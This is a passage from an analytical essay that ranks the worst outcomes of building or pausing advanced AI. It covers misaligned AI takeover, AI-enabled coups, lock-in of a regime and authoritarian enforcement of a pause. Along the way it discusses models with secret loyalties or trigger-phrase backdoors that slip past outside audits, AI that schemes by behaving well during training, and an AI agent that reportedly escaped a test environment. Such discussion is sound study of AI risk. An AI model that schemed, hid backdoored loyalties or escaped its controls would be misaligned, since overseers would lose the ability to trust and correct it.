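Gradual disempowerment could be just as comfortable for a time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer and crime falls, but people's share of the economy and influence over government shrink. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, even if entertainment is nearly free. That could end in extinction, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers humans unlikely to survive the process for long.

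People disagree about whether a comfortable life without power is a catastrophe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds it especially plausible that a takeover would be a catastrophe if humanity loses control over its future. But when *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 survey, asked readers for the mildest outcome they would call doom, about 80% of the 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. Such a small group of volunteers is weak evidence of what most people think.

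The poll also listed harsher outcomes. In one, an AI overheats Earth but saves a thousand people in a bunker, and their descendants later repopulate the planet. In another, an AI keeps a thousand people in a space station forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe stranger possibilities, which they offer as illustrations rather than predictions. An AI might isolate people so that they can't kill each other, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might move everyone into a simulation in which the first people to master the software rule the rest until the stars burn out.

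Some survivors might have lives worse than death, even if the AI doesn't hate people. Greenblatt suggests that it might threaten to harm them to extract something from another powerful being that cares about them, and then carry out the threat. It might also keep people in a terrible condition because training left it with a distorted preference about humans.

Greenblatt's definition of death excludes part of this range. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, he would count them all as dead and the result as extinction. But if extinction means only that everyone has died in the ordinary sense, those people have survived, and this outcome belongs on the list.

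Four possible futures show how much the ranking depends on the standard of badness:

| Future under AI rule | Deaths among people now alive | Survivors' lives | Long-run value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives comfortably | None | Good | Nearly all |
| Half of humanity dies and the rest recover | 4 billion | Hard, then decent | Nearly all |
| A thousand people live in a space station forever | About 8 billion | Confined | Nearly all |
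| Everyone stays alive in endless agony | None | Worse than death | More than all |

The space station is the worst of the four outcomes if we count only deaths, and endless agony is then no worse than comfort. If we judge by the quality of survivors' lives, agony is clearly the worst and comfort the best. The four are about equally permanent, because people could not take power back in any of them, but permanence makes the agony far worse than brief suffering would be.

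The last column assumes that humanity would otherwise have settled much of space and that the AIs' own civilization has no value. Someone who expected humans to stay on Earth anyway would think the comfortable future loses very little. A total utilitarian who expected the AIs to have good lives might think all four futures lose very little.

### The worst life in the range

Leximin depends on the bottom of this range, not the average, so Greenblatt's estimate that half of humanity would die doesn't affect the comparison. That estimate is an average over futures in which nobody dies, some people die, or everybody dies.

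If only deaths matter, the worst outcome in which people survive is a takeover that leaves a handful of them alive, which is barely better than extinction. Someone who cares about the quality of survivors' lives would instead consider endless agony the worst, and may rank it below extinction.

Whether to include the agony therefore matters more than any of Greenblatt's percentages. He thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to harm people, and he gives no figure for fates worse than death. Anyone who dismisses those fates as unrealistic is left with something like the space station, which many people might still prefer to death.

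If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, survival is less likely, and any survivors would probably live badly. Only the second point matters under leximin, which compares how bad outcomes are without weighing their probability. So someone who accepts their argument but still considers survival a realistic possibility may have to rank building's second-worst outcome lower than someone who expects AIs to be slightly kind would.

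## A small group seizes lasting power with AI

One person or a small group could also use AI to gain lasting, unaccountable rule over a country or the world. Solving misalignment might even make this easier, because a ruler needs AI that obeys.

### How AI could replace the people rulers depend on

Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, and they fall if enough refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They focus on systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think a coup would most likely come from heads of state, military officials or the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

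The most direct method would be to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs with AI. Drones and robots that answer to one commander would not refuse to fire on a crowd. AI workers could keep ports and power stations running through a general strike, and AI officials would not leak the plan to a newspaper. A head of state could prepare much of this openly by having the armed forces buy systems that put the leader's orders ahead of the law.

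An AI system might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to work normally while covertly advancing one person's interests. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists this as the sophisticated form of model tampering. In cruder forms, the model shows a steady political bias or misbehaves when given a particular trigger phrase. A secretly loyal model could work out for itself when and how to help. If developers used it to build its successors, it could pass on the loyalty, which could eventually reach the armed forces' own systems. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built the first test models with a limited form of this loyalty and found that audits from the outside can miss it.

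A few people could also keep the best models to themselves. Once AI does most AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals, and its executives or government overseers could restrict access in the name of security. The market is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Three competitors can still check one another, and market share isn't military power, but a group seeking to seize power might need only a short lead over its rivals.

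*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly objects that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain well why correction would fail. Strikes, mutinies and leaks work because people withhold their cooperation, so they fail against a ruler who doesn't need it. Whether the power becomes harmful depends on who holds it, since a ruler nobody can remove might still govern well.

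Some AI-assisted repression is possible with existing technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares systems already in use under different kinds of government. Features that help repression, such as weak oversight and the pooling of everyone's data, appear in democracies as well as autocracies, and they don't require very advanced or accurate AI. A pause would leave these systems in place. But governments that use them still need human police and soldiers, whose refusal to follow orders has brought down earlier regimes.

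### Why such a regime might never end

Lock-in is a state of affairs that nobody can change from within. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later argued in detail that AI could lock in a regime. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

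They ask whether the things that ended past regimes could still end one backed by AI. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a world government, no such countries would exist. Armies and security forces sometimes turn on their leaders, but AI forces aligned with the ruler would not.

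Leaders also die, and their successors often want something different. Caplan considers succession the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Advanced medicine might end aging, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that this alone would have kept the average dictator in power only four years longer. Other people seem to be a greater threat to dictators than aging, so an army that can't defect would help them more than a longer life.

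A regime could also preserve its founder's aims without keeping the founder alive. A written constitution can't say what its authors would have thought about a new technology, but an AI trained on those aims could judge new cases, and so could a software copy of the founder's brain. The regime would store many copies in different places and correct any copy that disagreed with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of containing a particular error and the errors are independent. The chance that at least two of three copies contain it is

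$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or 3 in 10,000. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 1 in 100,000.

A perfectly stored AI might still change its mind as it learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could restart the original version whenever a hard decision came up, brief several copies in different ways, and let them discuss the answer. Copies with less experience could supervise those with more. If a line of argument kept unsettling the AIs, the regime could forbid it, or even stop all work on philosophy and technology. Such bans could let the regime's aims last forever, even if those aims would not survive scrutiny.

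The regime would also have to stop its subjects from building powerful weapons or a rival state, or from leaving to found a civilization in space. An extreme way to do this would be to assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight high-end chips cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues think those chips probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost

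$$\$10 \times 8{,}760 \times 8\ \text{billion} \approx \$700\ \text{trillion}$$

a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would bring the bill down to $7 trillion, which a world made rich by AI could afford. Less surveillance would probably be enough.

Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure that a regime could store its aims and defend itself against opponents. They are less sure that developers can align AI with those aims and keep the aims from drifting. They are especially confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, where it could let everything stagnate. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

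These claims are about what is possible, not what is likely. They also assume that a regime already dominates the world. A coup gives its leaders control of only one country, and other countries, some with nuclear weapons, would resist any attempt to take over the rest. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, cites a forecast by users of the prediction website Metaculus of a 74% chance that power will remain divided after AI transforms the world.

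Divided power would limit a tyranny but might not end it. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make outsiders reluctant to intervene. Althaus and his co-authors point out that internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A regime with nuclear weapons, an obedient AI army and no succession problem might outlast all of them, even if it never governed anyone outside its borders.

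Lock-in requires AI that does what the regime wants, but building it is easier than solving alignment in general. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant regime could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban competitors. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers can't align even human-level AI, misaligned AIs would probably end up ruling the world. So the more confident someone is that alignment will work, the more they should worry about human rulers relative to misaligned AI.

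### Whether human rule would be worse than AI rule

In a January 2025 Forethought essay, Davidson compares how bad human takeover and AI takeover would be in expectation, averaging over the possible rulers according to how likely each is. He leans tentatively toward the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson compares how people and AIs acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does, because nobody can read other people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers can monitor a system constantly during training and try to reward only good behavior. Davidson considered the AI models of early 2025 much nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He admits that later models might be worse, because developers would increasingly train them on automatically scored tasks such as coding. This could teach an AI to finish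 on time and avoid unnecessary work rather than to be kind.

Several readers replied that good behavior in training is poor evidence of good aims. A capable AI with almost any goal would behave well while people could still correct it, so training would reward a scheming AI as much as a kind one. Another reader doubted that a chatbot of the time would stop being nice if it knew it had complete power over someone. But taking over the world is so unlike anything in training that good behavior in other situations may not carry over. Davidson's premise is therefore plausible only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, because otherwise an AI that takes over could want almost anything.

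Even if AIs have better values than people on average, the ones that seize power may not. Davidson drew a graph in which AIs have better values on average but vary more. Suppose five people and five AIs each get a score out of 10 for how well they would rule. Only those who score below 5 would seize power.

| | Scores | Average of the group | Average of those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 4 |
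| AIs | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 2 |

The AIs have the better average, but the only AI that seizes power is worse than both of the people who do.

Davidson thinks this picture is too hard on AI. More power helps with almost any long-term goal, good or bad, so whether an AI takes over depends mainly on whether it respects the law and people's freedom. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept such limits, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values. In the extreme case where takeover were unrelated to the scores, any of the five AIs might take over, and the expected score would be 7 instead of 2.

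The example's scores for people may also be too high. Davidson expects someone who seizes power for a small group to be self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Suppose one of the two people with a 4 is a sadist who should have a 1. The average for people who seize power drops to 2.5, which is still better than the AI's 2, but the worst person is now worse than the worst AI. Whether someone prefers human or AI rule would then depend on whether they compare averages or worst cases.

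Leximin therefore gives human cruelty more weight than Davidson does. He weights a sadistic ruler by probability, but under leximin a realistic possibility of one is enough for it to count in full.

Davidson offers one reason for optimism about even a bad ruler. Many tyrants hurt people to get or keep something, and a ruler with secure power and highly advanced technology would have less need to. But tyrants often treat people well for practical reasons too. One reader argued that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its help, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he liked with an AI. Security would remove the practical reasons for both cruelty and restraint, so the ruler's treatment of people would depend on what he or she wanted for its own sake.

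Davidson's remaining argument is that an AI able to take over the world would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a person, for example in handling threats and managing dangerous new technologies. He calls this "a very big deal" but concedes that a human ruler could follow an AI's advice. Skill is also reassuring only in a ruler with decent aims, because a competent sadist would do more harm than a clumsy one. Under a worst-case rule, the argument is a weak reason to prefer an AI ruler to a human one.

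### Replies in favor of human rule

The most common objection is that misaligned AI is much more likely to kill everyone than a small group in power is. Almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Most of what people want beyond physical comfort, such as being loved or feared, involves other people, so even a tyrant would probably want subjects. The reader who brought up Hitler replied that AI companions could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones, and that an uncaring dictator might prefer them. This is possible, but a ruler who replaced everyone else would still be alive, so humanity would not quite be extinct.

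Another reader thought that human rule would be easier to recover from, because people die, change their minds and care about many things, so a dictatorship might eventually give way to something better. But someone who had seized power would presumably ask a superintelligent AI how to keep it, and the AI might suggest methods like those Finnveden and his co-authors describe. Recovery seems likely only if the ruler doesn't want lock-in or can't achieve it.

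Another possibility is that a tyrant would harm only what was nearby. Few power-seekers care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well even if the ruler's own surroundings were horrible. But many people have strong views about how everyone should live, and a ruler with such views would impose them on distant societies too. A ruler might also want to stop free societies elsewhere from growing into rivals.

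Some readers questioned whether the two kinds of takeover are separate. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who stage a coup with AI have to trust it to seize power for them, at a time when they can't easily use other people to control it. A misaligned AI could take the power for itself. An AI might even start the coup by offering ambitious people its help, to divide its opponents.

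Others have suggested that a human takeover could prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. If a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it might then be an improvement. Davidson answered that the race would be fiercer if the winner could rule the world and the losers might be ruled by someone else. This dispute matters a great deal for policy, but it concerns how likely each outcome is, not how bad it would be.

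### Rulers who want people to suffer

The most worrying rulers may be ideological fanatics. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors define fanatics by three traits: absolute certainty, a belief that humanity is divided into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. By their count, fanatics were responsible for 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800, or 69% of all such deaths. They acknowledge that many of their classifications are debatable, but the broad pattern probably doesn't depend on a few hard cases.

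Davidson's hope that a secure ruler would mellow is less plausible if the ruler is a fanatic. Rulers have often used torture to extract confessions or frighten opponents, and one with perfect control would not need it for those purposes. But Althaus and co-authors argue that the cruelty of the Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons often went beyond what such purposes required. They suspect that the perpetrators also thought their victims deserved to suffer. Someone who believes this has no reason to stop after winning. The number of people treated as enemies might even grow, because members of a movement can prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments for more people.

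The survey on eternal punishment described earlier suggests that some people share this belief, but only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion, and even they often gave inconsistent answers. Wanting to create a hell correlated with a measure of sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, but they mean that the people most drawn to eternal punishment are somewhat more likely to have traits that would make them dangerous rulers.

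Religious belief would not necessarily lead anyone to build a hell. The researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed it, and most believers would probably consider it blasphemous to take over a judgment that belongs to God. But the researchers fear that a ruler might misread scripture or use it to excuse sadism. They also imagine a far-fetched case in which a sycophantic AI makes the world match a believer's scripture, hell included, without being asked.

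Good advice would not reliably help either. One proposal for aligning AI is to have it do what its users would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Althaus and co-authors doubt that this would reform a fanatic, who may see new evidence as a temptation and want to become more devout, not more open-minded. An AI that followed a fanatic's deepest wishes might protect their beliefs instead of correcting them. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that a human ruler could avoid blunders by listening to AI. Althaus and co-authors therefore suggest that the worst futures may come from AI that obeys fanatics rather than from misaligned AI.

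They think fanatics will probably not conquer the world. Liberal democracies produce about three-quarters of the world's income, and the leading AI companies are based in the United States. Dogmatism also leads to bad science, as when the Nazis rejected relativity as "Jewish physics", and intolerance makes it hard to keep allies. But most fanatics who gained power did so through a violent coup or revolution, and an AI-enabled coup inside a leading country could give them its technology before these weaknesses had time to undermine them.

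### Which of the two is the worse outcome of building

If we count only deaths, the worst versions of the two outcomes are about equally bad. A misaligned AI might leave a handful of people alive, and a ruler with an AI workforce might keep only a few companions alive, so nearly 8 billion people would die in either case.

For survivors, life under the worst human ruler seems at least as bad as life under the worst misaligned AI. An AI might torture people to carry out a threat, or because training gave it a distorted preference about them, but a vindictive ruler would make their suffering the goal. The worst cases may be equally bad, since an AI could in principle pick up a fanatic's values from its makers. But the human case is much easier to take seriously, because many people in history have tortured others for the sake of it, while there is no precedent for an AI doing so after taking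 over the world.

It is less clear whether rule by a small group or a misaligned AI would be worse in the long run. A ruler with ordinary human tastes might preserve friendship, art and some happiness, while an AI with alien goals might create nothing of value, so human rule looks better in many cases. But for anyone who counts future lives, a regime that punishes its enemies forever is worse than a misaligned AI that leaves the universe empty.

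Leximin doesn't require deciding which of the two is worse, because both are possible results of building and the comparison uses only the worse one. Human rulers are a more believable route to endless agony than a misaligned AI. Someone who dismisses endless agony under a misaligned AI as too far-fetched would still have to argue that no vindictive person could ever seize power with AI, or that such a regime could not last, before ruling out that outcome of building. The second argument is more promising, because the evidence that a regime could be permanent is mostly theoretical, while the evidence for human cruelty is strong.

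## A pause enforced by an authoritarian state

One candidate for the second-worst outcome of pausing is authoritarian enforcement, in which governments maintain the pause through surveillance and coercion that grow into repressive rule. Hardly anyone who supports a pause wants this, but a long pause might fail without such enforcement.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett set out this worry in 2023. He was writing about an indefinite pause, meaning legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance of one at between 10% and 50%. His argument has four premises:

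1. Governments tend to extend pauses that they meant to be temporary.
2. Any country that breaks the pause gains enormously.
3. Training advanced AI gets cheaper until small groups can do it.
4. Stopping small groups everywhere takes global surveillance, and probably a world government.

If all four are true, an indefinite pause either collapses or turns into something like a global police state. Barnett considered this conclusion uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He said a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think anyone had shown that one was imminent.

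In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom had already described what such a state might look like. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys civilization by default, as nuclear weapons might have done if anyone could make one from ordinary materials. The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce a black ball, and that civilization will then almost certainly be devastated unless it gets much better at policing individuals and governing the whole world. An AI would be a black ball if it could kill everyone and a small group could train it cheaply.

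Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers for analysis. If the computers detect something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and can send the police. Bostrom calculated that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's income. He offers it as an illustration of what prevention might require, and he is aware that a tyrant could misuse it.

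The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that governments probably can't establish a global pause, and that it would do more harm than good if they could. She thought the institutions enforcing it would make the risk of permanent tyranny unacceptably high. She left the detailed case for this to Barnett, so her claim about tyranny depends largely on his premises.

### Temporary pauses that become permanent

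Some past moratoriums were temporary, while others led to lasting restrictions. Biologists suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974 but soon resumed it, and the US government eventually lifted its 2014 pause on funding "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up closing all its reactors. Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to a lasting treaty in 1963, but this example is weaker because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

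A pause on AI might be especially hard to lift. If governments demand proof that a new system is safe, developers may be unable to provide it for decades, since a misaligned AI could hide its intentions during tests. Chips would also keep improving unless the pause covered them. Belrose expected their performance for a given price to double every two and a half years, a 16-fold gain over a decade. Lifting the pause could then cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, which might lead governments to delay lifting it.

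So the premise is plausible, but the argument no longer depends much on it, because some current proposals are openly long-term. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last as long as it takes to solve alignment, potentially decades. They suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods work for superintelligence.

A long ban doesn't have to be a harsh one, though. Germany did not need a police state to close its reactors, and many countries forbid human cloning with ordinary laws. But reactors are hard to hide, and few people have much to gain from cloning a human being. A ban on AI may need harsher enforcement if breaking it is both very profitable and easy to conceal.

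### Whether countries would cheat

Barnett compares countries that would refuse to pause AI to tax havens. Most governments would like every country to tax capital properly, but some countries get rich by refusing, and nobody has managed to stop them. The temptation to refuse a pause would be far greater, because AI might make one country richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Countries that wanted the pause might then have to go to war with those that didn't. Belrose adds that the ban on chemical weapons is a poor precedent, because human-level AI would be much more useful than those weapons.

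All of this assumes that a country can keep control of the AI it builds. A country that expects to lose control has less reason to cheat, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much less. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the other state gets something between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner's advantage matters. If the winner loses control, both states lose $C$.

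Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the safe loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a half chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, then with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty its chance of winning rises to about 82%. It prefers to keep pausing if

$$0.5 \ge 0.82 \times (0.85 - 0.15\,C),$$

which is true when $C$ is at least 1.6. In other words, a mutual pause is in each state's own interest if losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the rival is already racing, the threshold rises to about 8.9. Between those two numbers, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections could make the difference. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

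States that are behind are harder to persuade to pause. If the leading state has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will join a mutual pause even if $C$ is 0, but the trailing state will join only if $C$ is above about 3.6.

Most governments would presumably consider human extinction much worse than 1.6 times the value of winning, but their choice depends on what they believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These are signs of concern, but the same governments let companies continue developing AI.

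A more serious limitation is that a state that pauses in the model still competes, only slowly enough to be perfectly safe, so somebody eventually gets a safe superintelligence. An indefinite ban removes that prize. If the ban leaves both states with a payoff of 0, the same as a safe loss, cheating is attractive whenever $0.85 > 0.15\,C$, so the pause holds only if $C$ is above about 5.7, up from 1.6. The model also has only two states, and each chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more states, pausing would be rational in fewer situations.

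The game therefore weakens Barnett's claim that every country gains by defecting, especially if the pause is expected to end. Major powers that want to pause don't need a world government or a war to make each other do it. But they would still have to stop companies and individuals at home from building advanced AI, and a government that was terrified of AI might police its citizens more eagerly than one that signed reluctantly.

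### How quickly dangerous AI gets cheaper

In 2023, Barnett estimated that $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations cost about $1 million. Based on a mid-range estimate of the human brain's computation, he thought this might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. One study of image recognition also found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. Even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, the ordinary fall in prices could offset the increase within about a decade.

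More recent figures show a much faster fall. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold per year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, an AI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents.

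Barnett's rates for chips and algorithms together imply that costs fall only three- to fourfold a year, but his figures are for training a new model, whereas Epoch's are for running one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold.

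The costs of training and running AI both matter to a pause. Training costs determine when a small group could build a dangerous AI from scratch, and running costs determine what the group could do with a stolen or leaked model, including using it for AI research.

A rough calculation shows how long a limit on chips might hold. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips without inspection. Running for a year at half their top speed, these chips could do about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous AI would take $10^{27}$ operations to train with today's algorithms. If that number falls to a third each year, the time until 16 chips are enough is

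$$\frac{\log\left(10^{27} / (2.5 \times 10^{23})\right)}{\log 3} \approx 7.5 \text{ years}.$$

A home computer a tenth as fast as one H100 would be enough after about 12 years. But if the pause slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its present pace, 16 chips would not be enough until 75 years had passed.

Barnett is right that limits on chips become less effective over time, but how quickly this happens depends on whether governments can suppress research. He thought suppressing it would take unprecedented monitoring, along with police to stop people from sharing ideas that would normally count as free speech.

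### What current proposals would monitor

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They say that home computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor so many machines, but say that doing so would certainly be morally undesirable. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. In effect, governments would closely watch a small number of people to avoid having to watch everyone.

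They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to make sure these people and their employers obey. AI companies might have inspectors in their offices and monitoring software on work computers. Automated systems could check their code, and researchers might need their plans approved before starting and their results approved before publishing. If that were not enough, researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones.

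To find secret projects, governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families, interview researchers, use lie detectors, search homes and offices, or run sting operations that offer people illegal work. The treaty leaves punishment to each country, but Scher thinks it could plausibly include prison.

Many of these measures already exist in other fields. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. Applying similar rules to tens of thousands of AI researchers would seriously restrict their freedom, but most people would hardly notice.

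Secret research would be hard to detect because it doesn't need much equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number that the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would probably need more chips to learn which of its ideas worked at scale. Even so, inspectors could not rely on finding the chips and would have to find the researchers.

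AI that can do its own research would also make it harder to find who is doing the research. A government can interview a few thousand experts, but copies of an AI can work anywhere there are chips to run them. Scher sees one advantage in that spying on AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than spying on people, but this helps only with computers that inspectors already know about.

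The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, presents the treaty as part of a broader plan. MIRI's *Summary* of its AI governance research, current as of April 2026, recommends that countries first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to shut down dangerous AI projects. They could build it before agreeing to halt anything. Under the plan, countries would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of better algorithms and steer key researchers toward safer work, while allowing narrow AI for purposes such as medicine.

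*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, is more explicit about punishment. It proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the ban would be permanent. A separate pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal agency had rules in place. The bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This bar is much lower than the treaty's and would give the agency considerable discretion over whom to pursue. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence.

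In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed far less intrusive limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the limits would control the pace of development rather than pause it. The leading companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

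Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so as it stands it would coerce nobody. But OpenAI wants shared rules because a company that is cautious on its own loses ground to competitors. It paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". Rules that bind reluctant competitors would need some enforcement, though a handful of large companies would be much easier to police than the general public.

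### Where the argument starts to bite

These proposals differ mainly in how far enforcement has to reach:

| Kind of pause | What governments watch | Whom they coerce |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits on capability | The most advanced models | A few AI companies |
| A chip-based pause of a few years | Large data centers and chip factories | Companies that own or make AI chips |
| A halt lasting decades | Chips and research | Also thousands or tens of thousands of researchers |
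| An indefinite ban after AI becomes cheap | Personal computers and private communication | Potentially everyone |

Barnett's argument has little force against a chip-based pause of a few years. Training the most advanced AI takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could enforce the pause much as they enforce rules on nuclear material, by inspecting sites rather than following people. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, and his warning about a police state concerned pauses lasting more than a few decades.

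The argument gains force when a pause restricts research, because enforcement then has to cover what people think about, write and tell each other. A government with these powers could accuse an inconvenient scientist or journalist of helping a secret AI project, and outsiders would have trouble checking the charge if the evidence was classified. Scher warns that without proper safeguards, bad actors could use the monitoring for political repression and for suppressing legitimate research.

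It applies fully once a group could train dangerous AI, or run a stolen one, on computers too small to find. In the calculation above, that point comes after about seven and a half years if algorithms keep improving at their past rate, and much later if the research ban works. A successful research ban therefore protects the public from much harsher measures. But the ban has to keep working, because a single leaked breakthrough could bring that point several years closer.

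The pause's start date also matters. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. Once such an AI exists, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would take more invasive monitoring. They also expect that the longer governments wait, the more chips and secret facilities there will be. People who fear authoritarian enforcement therefore have some reason to prefer an early pause to a late one, if they expect a pause at all.

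One critic replied to Barnett that governments would almost certainly rather abandon a pause than become totalitarian to preserve it. That is probably the more likely outcome in democracies, but China and Russia already have extensive systems of control and might see the choice differently. Officials anywhere could also create a police state gradually, by adding a measure each time a loophole appeared. Barnett accepted that his argument could show either that an indefinite pause would fail or that it would succeed with terrible consequences. Under leximin, the dangers of AI built in secret also count among the possible outcomes of a pause that might fail.

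### Whether the regime could become permanent

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He thought that new technology and the absence of other countries could remove the two weaknesses described earlier, succession and comparison with freer neighbors. He also worried that people who feared some other catastrophe might use it to justify extraordinary powers. Barnett and Belrose have the same worry about people who fear AI.

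The 5% is a guess that predates modern AI, and Caplan didn't have an AI pause in mind. His conditional guesses are more useful here. He would raise the chance to 25% if the world came to have only one country, and lower it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall. By this reasoning, a world government that ran a pause would be dangerous, but a treaty among independent countries would leave most of the usual checks in place.

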